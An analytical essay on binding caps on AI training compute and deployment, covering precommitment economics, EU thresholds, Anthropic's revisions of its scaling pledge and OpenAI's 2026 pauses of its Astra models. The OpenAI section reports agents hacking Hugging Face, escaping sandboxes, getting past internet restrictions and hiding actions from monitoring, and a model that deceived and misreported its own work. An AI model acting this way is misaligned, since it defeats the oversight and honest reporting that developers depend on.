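# Binding caps on training compute and risky AI deployments: can a developer be held to a limit it would otherwise exceed?

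## What a binding cap is and why a developer might need one

A binding cap on AI development is a hard limit, set in advance, on how much computation a developer may use to train a model or on which risky systems it may deploy. Researchers, campaigners and, lately, some AI companies have proposed such caps because the most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs, and a company in the middle of a promising run is badly placed to judge when to stop. A cap far above anything a developer plans to do changes nothing, so the difficulty is mostly in holding a developer to a limit it would otherwise exceed.

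### Counting computation

Training a model means repeatedly running data through it while adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers. This requires arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, each called a FLOP (floating-point operation). Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train the model. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, instead measures the speed of a chip or a cluster of chips.

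The simplest way to get the total is from the hardware. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, the European Commission (2025) gives developers the formula C = N · L · H · U: the number of chips, times the seconds they run, times their peak speed, times the share of that peak they actually reach. Take Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre. The peak speed of an H100 is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and the study puts typical utilisation at 20 to 60% and the usual length of a large run at two to four months. If one assumes 40% and 70 days (about 6 million seconds), the sum is

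16,384 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.4 × 6,000,000 s ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

which agrees with the study's own figure for the model.

A second method estimates the total from the model's design. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (word fragments). An outsider can compare the results of the two methods, but neither is exact, and the European Commission allows an error margin of 30% of the figure that the developer reports. An error of that size hardly matters for a duty to notify, but it matters for a prohibition, because a run declared at 9 × 10²³ FLOP could have used 1.17 × 10²⁴, which is over a ceiling of 10²⁴. Whoever drafts a cap therefore has to leave a margin below the ceiling or insist on better measurement.

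### Caps and thresholds

A threshold is a level above which an activity is still legal but carries extra duties. The AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. The law presumes that a model above this threshold poses "systemic risk", and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may still train and sell the model, and may argue that it does not pose systemic risk.

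A cap forbids the activity, while a safety rule allows it under conditions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes both. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10²¹ FLOP, developers would have to show that they follow safety rules. Above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a cap despite its name, states would prohibit development, possession and use, both military and civilian. A later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), also has two thresholds, with monitoring from 10²² FLOP and a ban from 10²⁴.

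Both drafts therefore forbid training at a tenth of the compute at which EU law requires notification. That is a heavy restriction to base on a rough measure, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give reasons against doing so. More compute is associated with a lower error rate in training, which is associated with greater capability and, in turn, greater risk, but each of these relationships is imprecise. They recommend using crude measures to trigger light, reversible duties and keeping burdensome restrictions for measures closer to the risk, such as tests of what a model can do. They would use compute mainly as a first filter.

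Supporters of caps reply mainly that capability tests come too late for a ban on training to depend on them. A developer can calculate the size of a training run before it begins, but can't test a model until it has been trained. Heim and Koessler themselves count early measurement among the advantages of compute. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* adds that limits must be hard and unambiguous to be verified and enforced, and that computation is far easier to control than the behaviour of software. The timing argument seems good for training but much weaker for deployment, since by then the model exists and its developer can test it.

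A cap can limit either the total computation used to train a model or the speed of that computation, and the choice matters. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, an older chip with a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week. A single chip would therefore need about a century to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 5,300 chips would need a week. A cap on the total applies equally to both, whereas a cap on speed stops the cluster but allows the single chip to continue. A speed cap also gives others time to notice a large training run. If no cluster may exceed 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes at least 116 days. Aguirre wants both kinds of limit, with a cap on the total computation that goes into a model and a rate limit on inference, the computation a finished model performs when people use it.

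A cap on chip ownership limits the number of chips instead of the number of operations, and inspectors can count chips. But developers use the same chips to train models and serve customers, so the cap restricts both, whether or not its drafters intended that. A cap on deployment doesn't limit training but forbids using the model, either through public release or inside the developer's own company. The temptation to break a cap is greatest here, because the developer has already spent the money and has a finished model.

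### Binding oneself in advance

In "Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization" (1955), the economist Robert Strotz gave the modern explanation of why someone would want to limit their own future choices. He described people who make the plan they judge best and later prefer to abandon it, though they have learned nothing new. This is called time inconsistency. Strotz saw two options for someone who expects it. They can give up the later option now, which is precommitment, or make only plans that their later self will be willing to carry out.

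Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, use the example of a gambler who plans to leave the casino if she loses and stay if she wins, but then does the reverse. They distinguish agents by how they handle this change of mind. A naive agent does not foresee it and keeps departing from her plans. A sophisticated agent foresees it and plans around it. A pre-committed agent has some means of holding herself to the original plan.

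In an example with invented numbers, a training run brings a benefit of 4 now and a loss of 6 later, and the developer halves the value of everything that is not immediate. When it decides whether to train, it counts the benefit in full and the loss at half, gets 4 − 3 = +1, and trains. One period earlier, both the benefit and the loss lie in the future, so it halves both, gets 2 − 3 = −1, and would give up as much as 1 to have the run blocked, even though nothing about the run itself differs between the two dates. At that earlier date, only a developer that knows its own habits would accept the cap, because a naive one fully intends to hold back and so thinks the cap is unnecessary.

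The reversal comes from the special weight the developer puts on the present moment, which economists call present bias. Impatience alone does not produce it. Suppose the developer instead halved values once for every period of delay. At the moment of choice it would still value training at 4 − 3 = +1. One period earlier it would value training at 2 − 1.5 = +0.5, because the cost would be two periods away and shrink to a quarter. Such a developer may be reckless, but it consistently wants to train, so it has no use for a cap.

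If new tests show that the run will cost 3 instead of 6, even the present-biased developer approves of it both in advance (2 − 1.5 = +0.5) and at the moment of choice (4 − 1.5 = +2.5). A cap with no exceptions blocks the run anyway. This drawback of precommitment explains why developers ask for exceptions. But exceptions are dangerous, because a developer that merely wants to train has an incentive to claim that it has learned something new.

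Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), looked at commitment between opponents. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, and an enemy who sees this has to expect a fight. This kind of commitment works only by changing what the other side believes, so it is useless if kept secret, whereas Strotz's planner can make a commitment that works even if nobody else knows about it.

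Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in "Rules Rather than Discretion" (1977) that time inconsistency can arise without impatience. In their example, a government would prefer that nobody build on a flood plain and announces that it will build no dams there. Once houses stand on the land, protecting them becomes the best policy. Builders foresee this, so they build. Kydland and Prescott's remedy is a rule that the government cannot reconsider case by case. A state that threatens to shut down oversized training runs may face the same problem, because leniency looks attractive once a run is over and the model is useful, and developers who expect leniency will train.

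### Three reasons for going too far

Overshoot means developing or deploying beyond the point where the developer, its rivals as a group, or society would have wanted it to stop. One cause is the developer's own time inconsistency, which is the only cause a self-imposed cap can fix on its own. Even then, the cap works only if the developer can't change it when tempted to exceed it. If the executives who are tempted to train can also amend the policy, the developer in the example will amend it to gain the +1.

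Harm to other people is another cause. Suppose, in the illustrative numbers, that only 1 of the later cost of 6 falls on the developer and 5 falls on everyone else. The developer now values the run at 2 − 0.5 = +1.5 in advance and 4 − 0.5 = +3.5 at the moment of choice. It wants the run at both dates, so it has no change of preference to guard against with a commitment, although the world as a whole loses 2. It might accept a cap out of conscience or to please its staff and customers, but it has no reason to keep one by its own calculation, so the limit has to come from an outside enforcer such as a state or a court.

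A developer might also need a cap because it fears a rival. Miotti cites Ian Hogarth, who chaired the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, for the claim that AI companies know their systems could be highly dangerous but are unable to stop racing. If a rival will do the same training run anyway and cause the same harm, a cap on one developer alone makes that developer give up the run's benefits and may leave the world no safer. The developer needs a mutual cap, with enough checking that each side believes the other is keeping to it. For Schelling's reasons, a promise to stop if the other side stops can help bring about such a cap, provided the other side can observe whether the promise is kept.

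In practice these motives mix, and a company that drops a limit can always blame its competitors. If it would exceed the limit even without competitors, an agreement among rivals won't be enough to keep it under the limit.

### Forbidding an option or charging for it

A cap can remove the option of exceeding it or attach a penalty to doing so. Computer scientists have compared the two approaches in models of present-biased planning, where a person working through a project step by step gives full weight to the effort of the next step and discounts everything after it.

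Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, show how a prohibition can help. A student has three weeks to finish two small projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both. Passing the course is worth 16 to her, but she halves the weight of any effort or reward that isn't immediate. She puts off both projects until the last week, when the 9 units of effort outweigh a later reward she values at only 8, and she drops the course. If the instructor requires one project by the end of the second week, she does one in week two and one in week three, and passes. The deadline leaves her better off by removing an option. Removing options never helps a time-consistent student, because she sticks to her plans.

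Such limits can help even people who know they are biased. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) studies people who foresee their later behaviour, and finds that removing a small share of their options can still improve the worst cases enormously.

Penalties can work even better than prohibitions, at least as measured by the reward needed to get a present-biased person to finish a project. In *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, Albers and Kraft (2017) prove that the best set of prohibitions may require up to 1/β times the reward that the best set of penalties requires, where β is the weight the person gives to the future. If β is one half, prohibitions may require up to twice the reward. Penalties never require a larger reward than prohibitions, because a penalty greater than the whole reward rules out an option as effectively as a prohibition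 does.

Penalties have an advantage over bans because of how people procrastinate. In an extreme case constructed by Albers and Kraft, a person follows a long path of tiny steps beside a shortcut that takes much more effort at once and is open at every step. She keeps walking because she always plans to take the shortcut next time. If the shortcut is banned, she faces the full length of the path and gives up. A small fee makes the shortcut look slightly worse today than tomorrow, so she keeps putting it off without giving up. Albers and Kraft also show that a designer can set the fees so that the threat alone is enough and the person never pays one.

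It is doubtful how much of this applies to AI. The model measures the reward needed to finish a worthwhile project and leaves out harm to bystanders. Paying a fee settles the matter for a student, but a fine paid after a dangerous run doesn't undo the run. The method for setting the fees also requires knowing how the person weighs each option, which a regulator can hardly know about a company. The safer lesson is that a penalty is equivalent to a cap only if it exceeds everything the developer could gain from the breach. A developer that expects an enormous prize may never be able to pay a fine that large.

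A penalty has to be larger to stop the developer if it is delayed or uncertain. In the illustrative training run, any immediate penalty over 1 is enough. If the penalty falls in the later period, it has to exceed 2, because the developer counts it at half its value. If there is also only an even chance that anyone discovers the breach, it has to exceed 4.

### Four tests for a cap

Outsiders may be able to detect a breach of a training cap because large training runs leave traces. Heim and Koessler note that the companies renting out the chips can measure their use without looking at a developer's data or designs. A developer's internal use of a model leaves far fewer traces. The detection lag, the time between a breach and others learning of it, matters as much as the chance of discovery.

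Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission, the providers' duties applied from August 2025 but its power to fine them only from August 2026, so for a year a provider could break the rules without risking a fine from the Commission.

Caps differ in who can change them. Miotti gives that power to an international agency, which could lift the ban if it had compelling evidence that it can build human-level AI safely. A company can normally change its own policy. A new government can also change laws and decrees. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

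A fixed cap on training compute becomes looser every year because more efficient algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. Post-training, the further training of an already trained model, could in 2024 add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to estimates Heim and Koessler cite. Erben and colleagues find that the link between initial training compute and capability has weakened further, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning while in use. They suggest adjusting thresholds as the frontier advances to cover only the ten or twenty most advanced models. That is sensible for a reporting duty, but a cap that rises with the leading models would not limit any developer.

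A cap therefore needs revising, but whoever can revise it can also loosen it. Miotti proposes that the states review the ceiling every year, and expects it to fall as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler also see good reasons to raise a threshold, for instance when experience shows that the models above it are harmless. One way to allow for both is to make the ceiling easy to lower and hard to raise.

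## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

Former OpenAI employees worried about the dangers of AI founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2023 the company promised to stop training more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a looser promise that depends on what its competitors do.

### The 2023 promise

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic (2023) sorted AI systems into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous biological materials. It rated Claude 2, its model at the time, ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or had a 50% success rate on tasks testing whether it could replicate itself. Before training such a model, Anthropic would need security that criminal and terrorist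 groups were unlikely to breach. It could deploy the model, even internally, only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get dangerous help from it.

The company promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale exceeded its ability to meet these requirements. "Scaling" included better algorithms as well as more computation, so the pledge limited capability rather than FLOP. A capability limit doesn't loosen as algorithms improve, but it depends on capability tests, which are much harder to get right than a count of operations.

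Anthropic planned to run the tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computation. It wanted the tests to trigger a warning while a model was still a sixfold increase below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided the warning at one test could grow at most fourfold before the next, which left a 1.5-fold margin. If a test triggered the warning and the security for the next level wasn't ready, Anthropic had to stop training. It could resume once the security was in place, or if it decided that the test had been too cautious and wrote a new one.

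The company made that judgement itself. An employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, reported every quarter to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside panel. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Trust, provided the company published the change before applying it. Anthropic also said it might loosen the restrictions substantially in an emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but not because of ordinary competition. In a footnote, it ruled out using the danger of other companies' models as an excuse for the danger of its own.

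### Amendments before 2026

The second version, in October 2024, dropped the fixed tests and the sixfold margin and allowed six months between full assessments instead of three. According to Anthropic, the shorter interval had led to rushed testing, and nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. In place of the fixed tests, the company had to argue that a model was far enough below the dangerous level, and treat the model as dangerous if it couldn't make that case. This is stricter than acting only when a test shows danger, though it leaves more to judgement.

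In March 2025 Anthropic gave up its promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Two months later it activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. It had just narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning staff who could access the systems that process the model. It reasoned that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk. A forum post titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared the same day *TIME* reported that Claude 4 Opus had triggered the new protections.

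A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also reversed Anthropic's 2023 position on rivals. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In that case, it would acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate. This exception for competition was in the policy at least nine months before the revision that made headlines.

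### Version 3.0

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to follow the recommendations on its own. The company's own plans include keeping the ASL-3 protections, publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and grading itself against public safety goals it describes as "not hard commitments".

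An appendix on competitors still contains a duty to delay. It covers "highly capable" models, at first defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty holds "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

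The policy doesn't require any delay if a careless competitor is close behind, or if Anthropic can't tell whether one is. The company expects that it often won't have enough information to tell. The previous version, by contrast, treated uncertainty about a model as a reason for restriction.

The clause also limits how long a pause can last. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead and needs six months to make a model safe. After a three-month pause, the lead is gone, and the company may resume with the safety work half done.

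Later amendments have gone both ways. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances and would "strongly consider" doing so, but this doesn't oblige it to pause. The newest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from July 2026, changes the trigger for the duty to delay a leading model. Anthropic won't consider the threshold crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is constant or slowing. Anthropic says it wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, but the duty now depends on a definition it has revised twice in five months.

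### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) credited the RSP with pushing it to build filters against help with chemical and biological weapons, and with the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months. But the policy's thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished.

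Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". The company could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would go against the intent of the policy. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

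Some of this was new information, which is a legitimate reason to revise a commitment. But Anthropic says it had already recognised in 2023 that meeting the highest levels alone would be difficult, and had hoped that governments would be coordinating safeguards by the time this mattered.

Critics saw the change as Anthropic giving in to competition. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) described the new framework as nonbinding. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, argued that the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* noted that the change came the same day as news that US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing Anthropic to give the military unrestricted access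 to Claude. The timing alone doesn't show that this pressure caused the change, and the pledge governed when Anthropic could train and release models, while Hegseth wanted fewer limits on their use.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's main competitors had already made their safety commitments depend partly on what rivals do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework lets the company lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has built or released a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework is looser. Its measures are recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's adoption of them may depend on whether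 others adopt similar ones.

OpenAI's clause is the strictest of these as written. It applies only once a rival has built the system, whereas Anthropic's 2025 footnote also applied if a rival was about to. OpenAI must also remain safer than the rival, but a developer can be safer than a reckless competitor and still be very unsafe. If each company may lower its standards to just above those of the least careful one, a single careless release can lower standards at all of them. At all three companies, the developer that wants the exception decides whether it applies.

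### Visibility, cost and the power to rewrite

Outsiders could easily see when Anthropic changed its rules, because it published each version with a change log, but it was harder for them to tell whether it followed those rules. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists shortfalls from the first year: it completed one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one domain ran tests not designed to establish the sixfold margin. These look minor, but the public knows about them only because Anthropic reviewed itself and published the result. The company has since promised a yearly outside review of whether it followed its procedures, though not of whether its models are safe.

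A breach carried no fine, and the policy gave no outsider a right to compensation. The penalty was damage to Anthropic's reputation, which mattered because the company used safety to attract customers and recruits. In 2026 Anthropic evidently thought that damage was worth accepting.

Anthropic also never had to break the pledge, because it could change it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose amendments, the board approves them, and the Trust is only consulted. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, summarising *TIME*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved version 3.0 unanimously. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member compared the old approach to Odysseus tying himself to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Odysseus,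 who had ordered his crew not to untie him whatever he said, Anthropic's leadership could release itself from the pledge.

### Was the pledge ever binding?

The best argument for the revision is that pausing alone may make the world less safe. If Anthropic stops and others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and Anthropic loses the models it needs for safety research and the influence that comes with them. This argument is plausible when rivals are close and the pause would be long. But it also depends on rivals continuing regardless, which fits poorly with Anthropic's claim that they copied its policy within months. Rivals that copied its promises may also copy its exceptions. Anthropic is also a poor judge of whether the world needs it at the frontier, because it has a financial interest in believing that it does.

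Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", and it had met the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost. It gave up the pledge because it expected the requirements for the next levels to be too hard to meet.

The opposing charge is that a pledge that lapses under competition was never binding. This seems right about the 2025 and 2026 versions, since competition is the reason AI companies most often give for going further than they would like. It is less fair to the 2023 version, under which ordinary competition was not an excuse. That version did impose a limit, but the board could remove it whenever it wanted, so it was a serious public statement of intent rather than a precommitment in Strotz's sense.

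One defender of the change had hoped that such policies would shape regulation, and argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this didn't require "ironclad" commitments. Later laws could adopt companies' voluntary safety practices as a minimum, and if no laws came, the practices would at least be better than nothing. That is a good reason to have a policy, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to rely on the policy's promise to pause. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* points out that an earlier essay had promised delays "if needed", and that it would be odd to take this to mean only if others delayed too.

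### Stronger ways to bind a company

Board approval added little, because the board faces the same competitive pressure as the managers. A veto for the Trust would have added more, especially one that applied only to loosening the policy. Anthropic told the 2023 Bletchley Park summit (*UK AI Safety Summit*) that the RSP was a formal directive of its board, which ultimately answered to the Trust. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a plan for the Trust to eventually elect a majority of the board. That gives the Trust influence over who votes on an amendment, but it can't vote on the amendment itself. Since April 2026 the Trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports and must approve the reviewers, but the company still only consults it on changes to the policy.

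Company law probably didn't prevent Anthropic from keeping its pledge. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh the public interest against profit. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that the board could dismiss the chief executive at great cost to shareholders and still win in court, if it had properly considered their interests. The same reasoning should protect a board that keeps to an expensive pause. But the commenter doubts that the Trust is a meaningful check.

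Anthropic could also have written the pledge into its corporate charter, which under Delaware law normally takes a shareholder vote to amend. But shareholders stand to gain from more training, so the charter would help most if amending it also required the Trust's consent.

A contract can give an outsider the right to stop the company or to claim damages. Anthropic used contracts to bind other firms, requiring those that distribute its models to accept similar safety measures. To bind itself, it would need a counterparty that loses if training goes ahead, since the two sides can always agree to cancel. An insurer liable for the damage might be a good choice, but a cloud provider would not, because it earns money from every training run.

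Only a licence or a law can stop a company from rewriting its own limit, and either can also bind its rivals. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, does this only in part. A large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial next to the cost of a large training run. The developer can still change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic addresses such laws in a separate compliance framework, so the penalty may not apply to promises it makes only in the RSP. A licence that allowed training above a given level only with approved safeguards would close both gaps. It would also answer Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, at least for competitors in the same jurisdiction.

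## Holding back risky deployments: OpenAI's Astra models in 2026

In 2026, the same year that Anthropic loosened its pledge to pause, OpenAI repeatedly held back its most capable models. Between July and November it paused training twice, released one model with restrictions and shelved another. OpenAI could have lifted any of these limits itself, but each stayed in place for a while.

### How a deployment cap works

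A deployment cap can keep a model from the public or allow it only for some users or purposes. It can also block the model's access to tools, such as those for running code or reaching the internet. The strictest caps also restrict use by the developer's own staff and automated systems.

A ban on releasing a model is easy to check because releases are public. A ban on using the model internally is about as hard to check as a ban on training, because outsiders can't see that use. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that independent evaluators have mostly tested models from outside, before release, although much of the risk depends on what developers do with them internally.

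A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw access at any time, but not once it has published the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone may have copied them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave this reason for postponing an open model indefinitely in July 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Νέα αναβολή για το μοντέλο GPT-5 με εντολή Άλτμαν*. A cap that takes effect after release can therefore still prevent further harm from a hosted model, but a cap on an open model has to work before the weights are published.

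The danger from deployment also grows with use. Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, has a 1 in 1,000 chance each day of doing something seriously harmful. Over 30 days the chance is about 3%, and over a year about 31%. The danger is greater if the agent is persistent. In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could pursue a goal through repeated attempts over a long period. Earlier models gave up when they ran into the limits of their sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, but this one often looked for ways around them. A developer can reduce the danger by limiting how long such a model runs and which tools it has, but a cap on training compute doesn't limit either.

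### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a model that reaches the next level, "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal.

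This cap is conditional, because OpenAI may release even a Critical model once it considers the safeguards sufficient. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, the staff behind these assessments, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

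### The summer pauses

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped its most capable models from working in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning (RL), a training stage in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports that this pause lasted two weeks but does not give its start or end date. The pause had ended by the time of publication, but the company's largest planned RL run was still on hold.

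Management seems to have chosen this pause. The framework requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI hadn't yet designated any model Critical. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports Altman saying that the break-in forced OpenAI to pause, but this describes the pressure of events, not an obligation.

The next step had a clearer basis in the rules. On the evening of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the break-in. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the next day that the company was pausing all internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown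 as required by the framework. But the framework's wording applies once a model reaches the Critical level, so OpenAI went a little further by acting when it could not rule that out.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring a model's reasoning and actions added roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, and said that the new security standards had caused great expense and delays. Anthropic, its main rival, didn't match the slowdown. It said on 14 August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down alone while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. This counts against the common claim that competition prevents any AI company from doing so, but only for delays of a few weeks.

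OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. It had written those requirements itself during the pause and judged for itself whether it had met them. It had also announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework, with the stated aim of extending the safeguards across training and deployment. It could instead have relaxed them without anyone's permission.

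### The restricted release of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, making it the first model to receive that rating. In tests led by experts, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer running it. The announcement also said that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. Two days later, OpenAI published the model's system card, its report on testing and safeguards, under the name GPT-6 Astra.

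OpenAI offered the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers, with wider access for cyber defenders to follow. For everyone else, it relied on several layers of protection. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters and monitoring had to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also tested whether the models would attack surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests when run without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did.

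The framework required safeguards before release, but OpenAI's leadership decided when they were sufficient. Outsiders could check some of Astra's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists alignment evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research group Apollo Research, and any customer could test whether Astra refused a forbidden request. Outsiders would find it much harder to learn who has privileged access or how OpenAI uses the unrestricted model internally. OpenAI can loosen the public restrictions at any time, and said they would create more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

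### The September pause

On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, as Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested its defences further.

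OpenAI said its safety case, the argument for why the run was safe, had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet. Stopping was the logical response once that assumption failed. The framework's requirement for safeguards on Critical models also supported stopping, but OpenAI had no settled rule requiring a valid safety case for each run. A week later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run, and said the company was still working on a framework to codify this.

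The incident also showed how slowly an internal limit can take effect. In August, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert was false. In September, the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, which was about five times as long as the rule allowed if the alert was of the highest priority.

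OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. The pause had lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had sent teams of AI agents to attack its research environments, and the agents had escaped their sandboxes and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. The company fixed these flaws and barred its models from the internet before restarting. It did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A rival that had paused when OpenAI did and waited for the announcement to resume would have paused three weeks longer than OpenAI.

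METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but in late October they said they had not verified this.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and its successor

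On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its assigned tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points and that safety involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

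Holding the model back looks more like a management decision than the application of a fixed rule. Jain referred to a high standard for models that reach users, and did not say that the model had crossed a new danger threshold. Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI hadn't put the model on sale, but they couldn't check what the company did with it internally.

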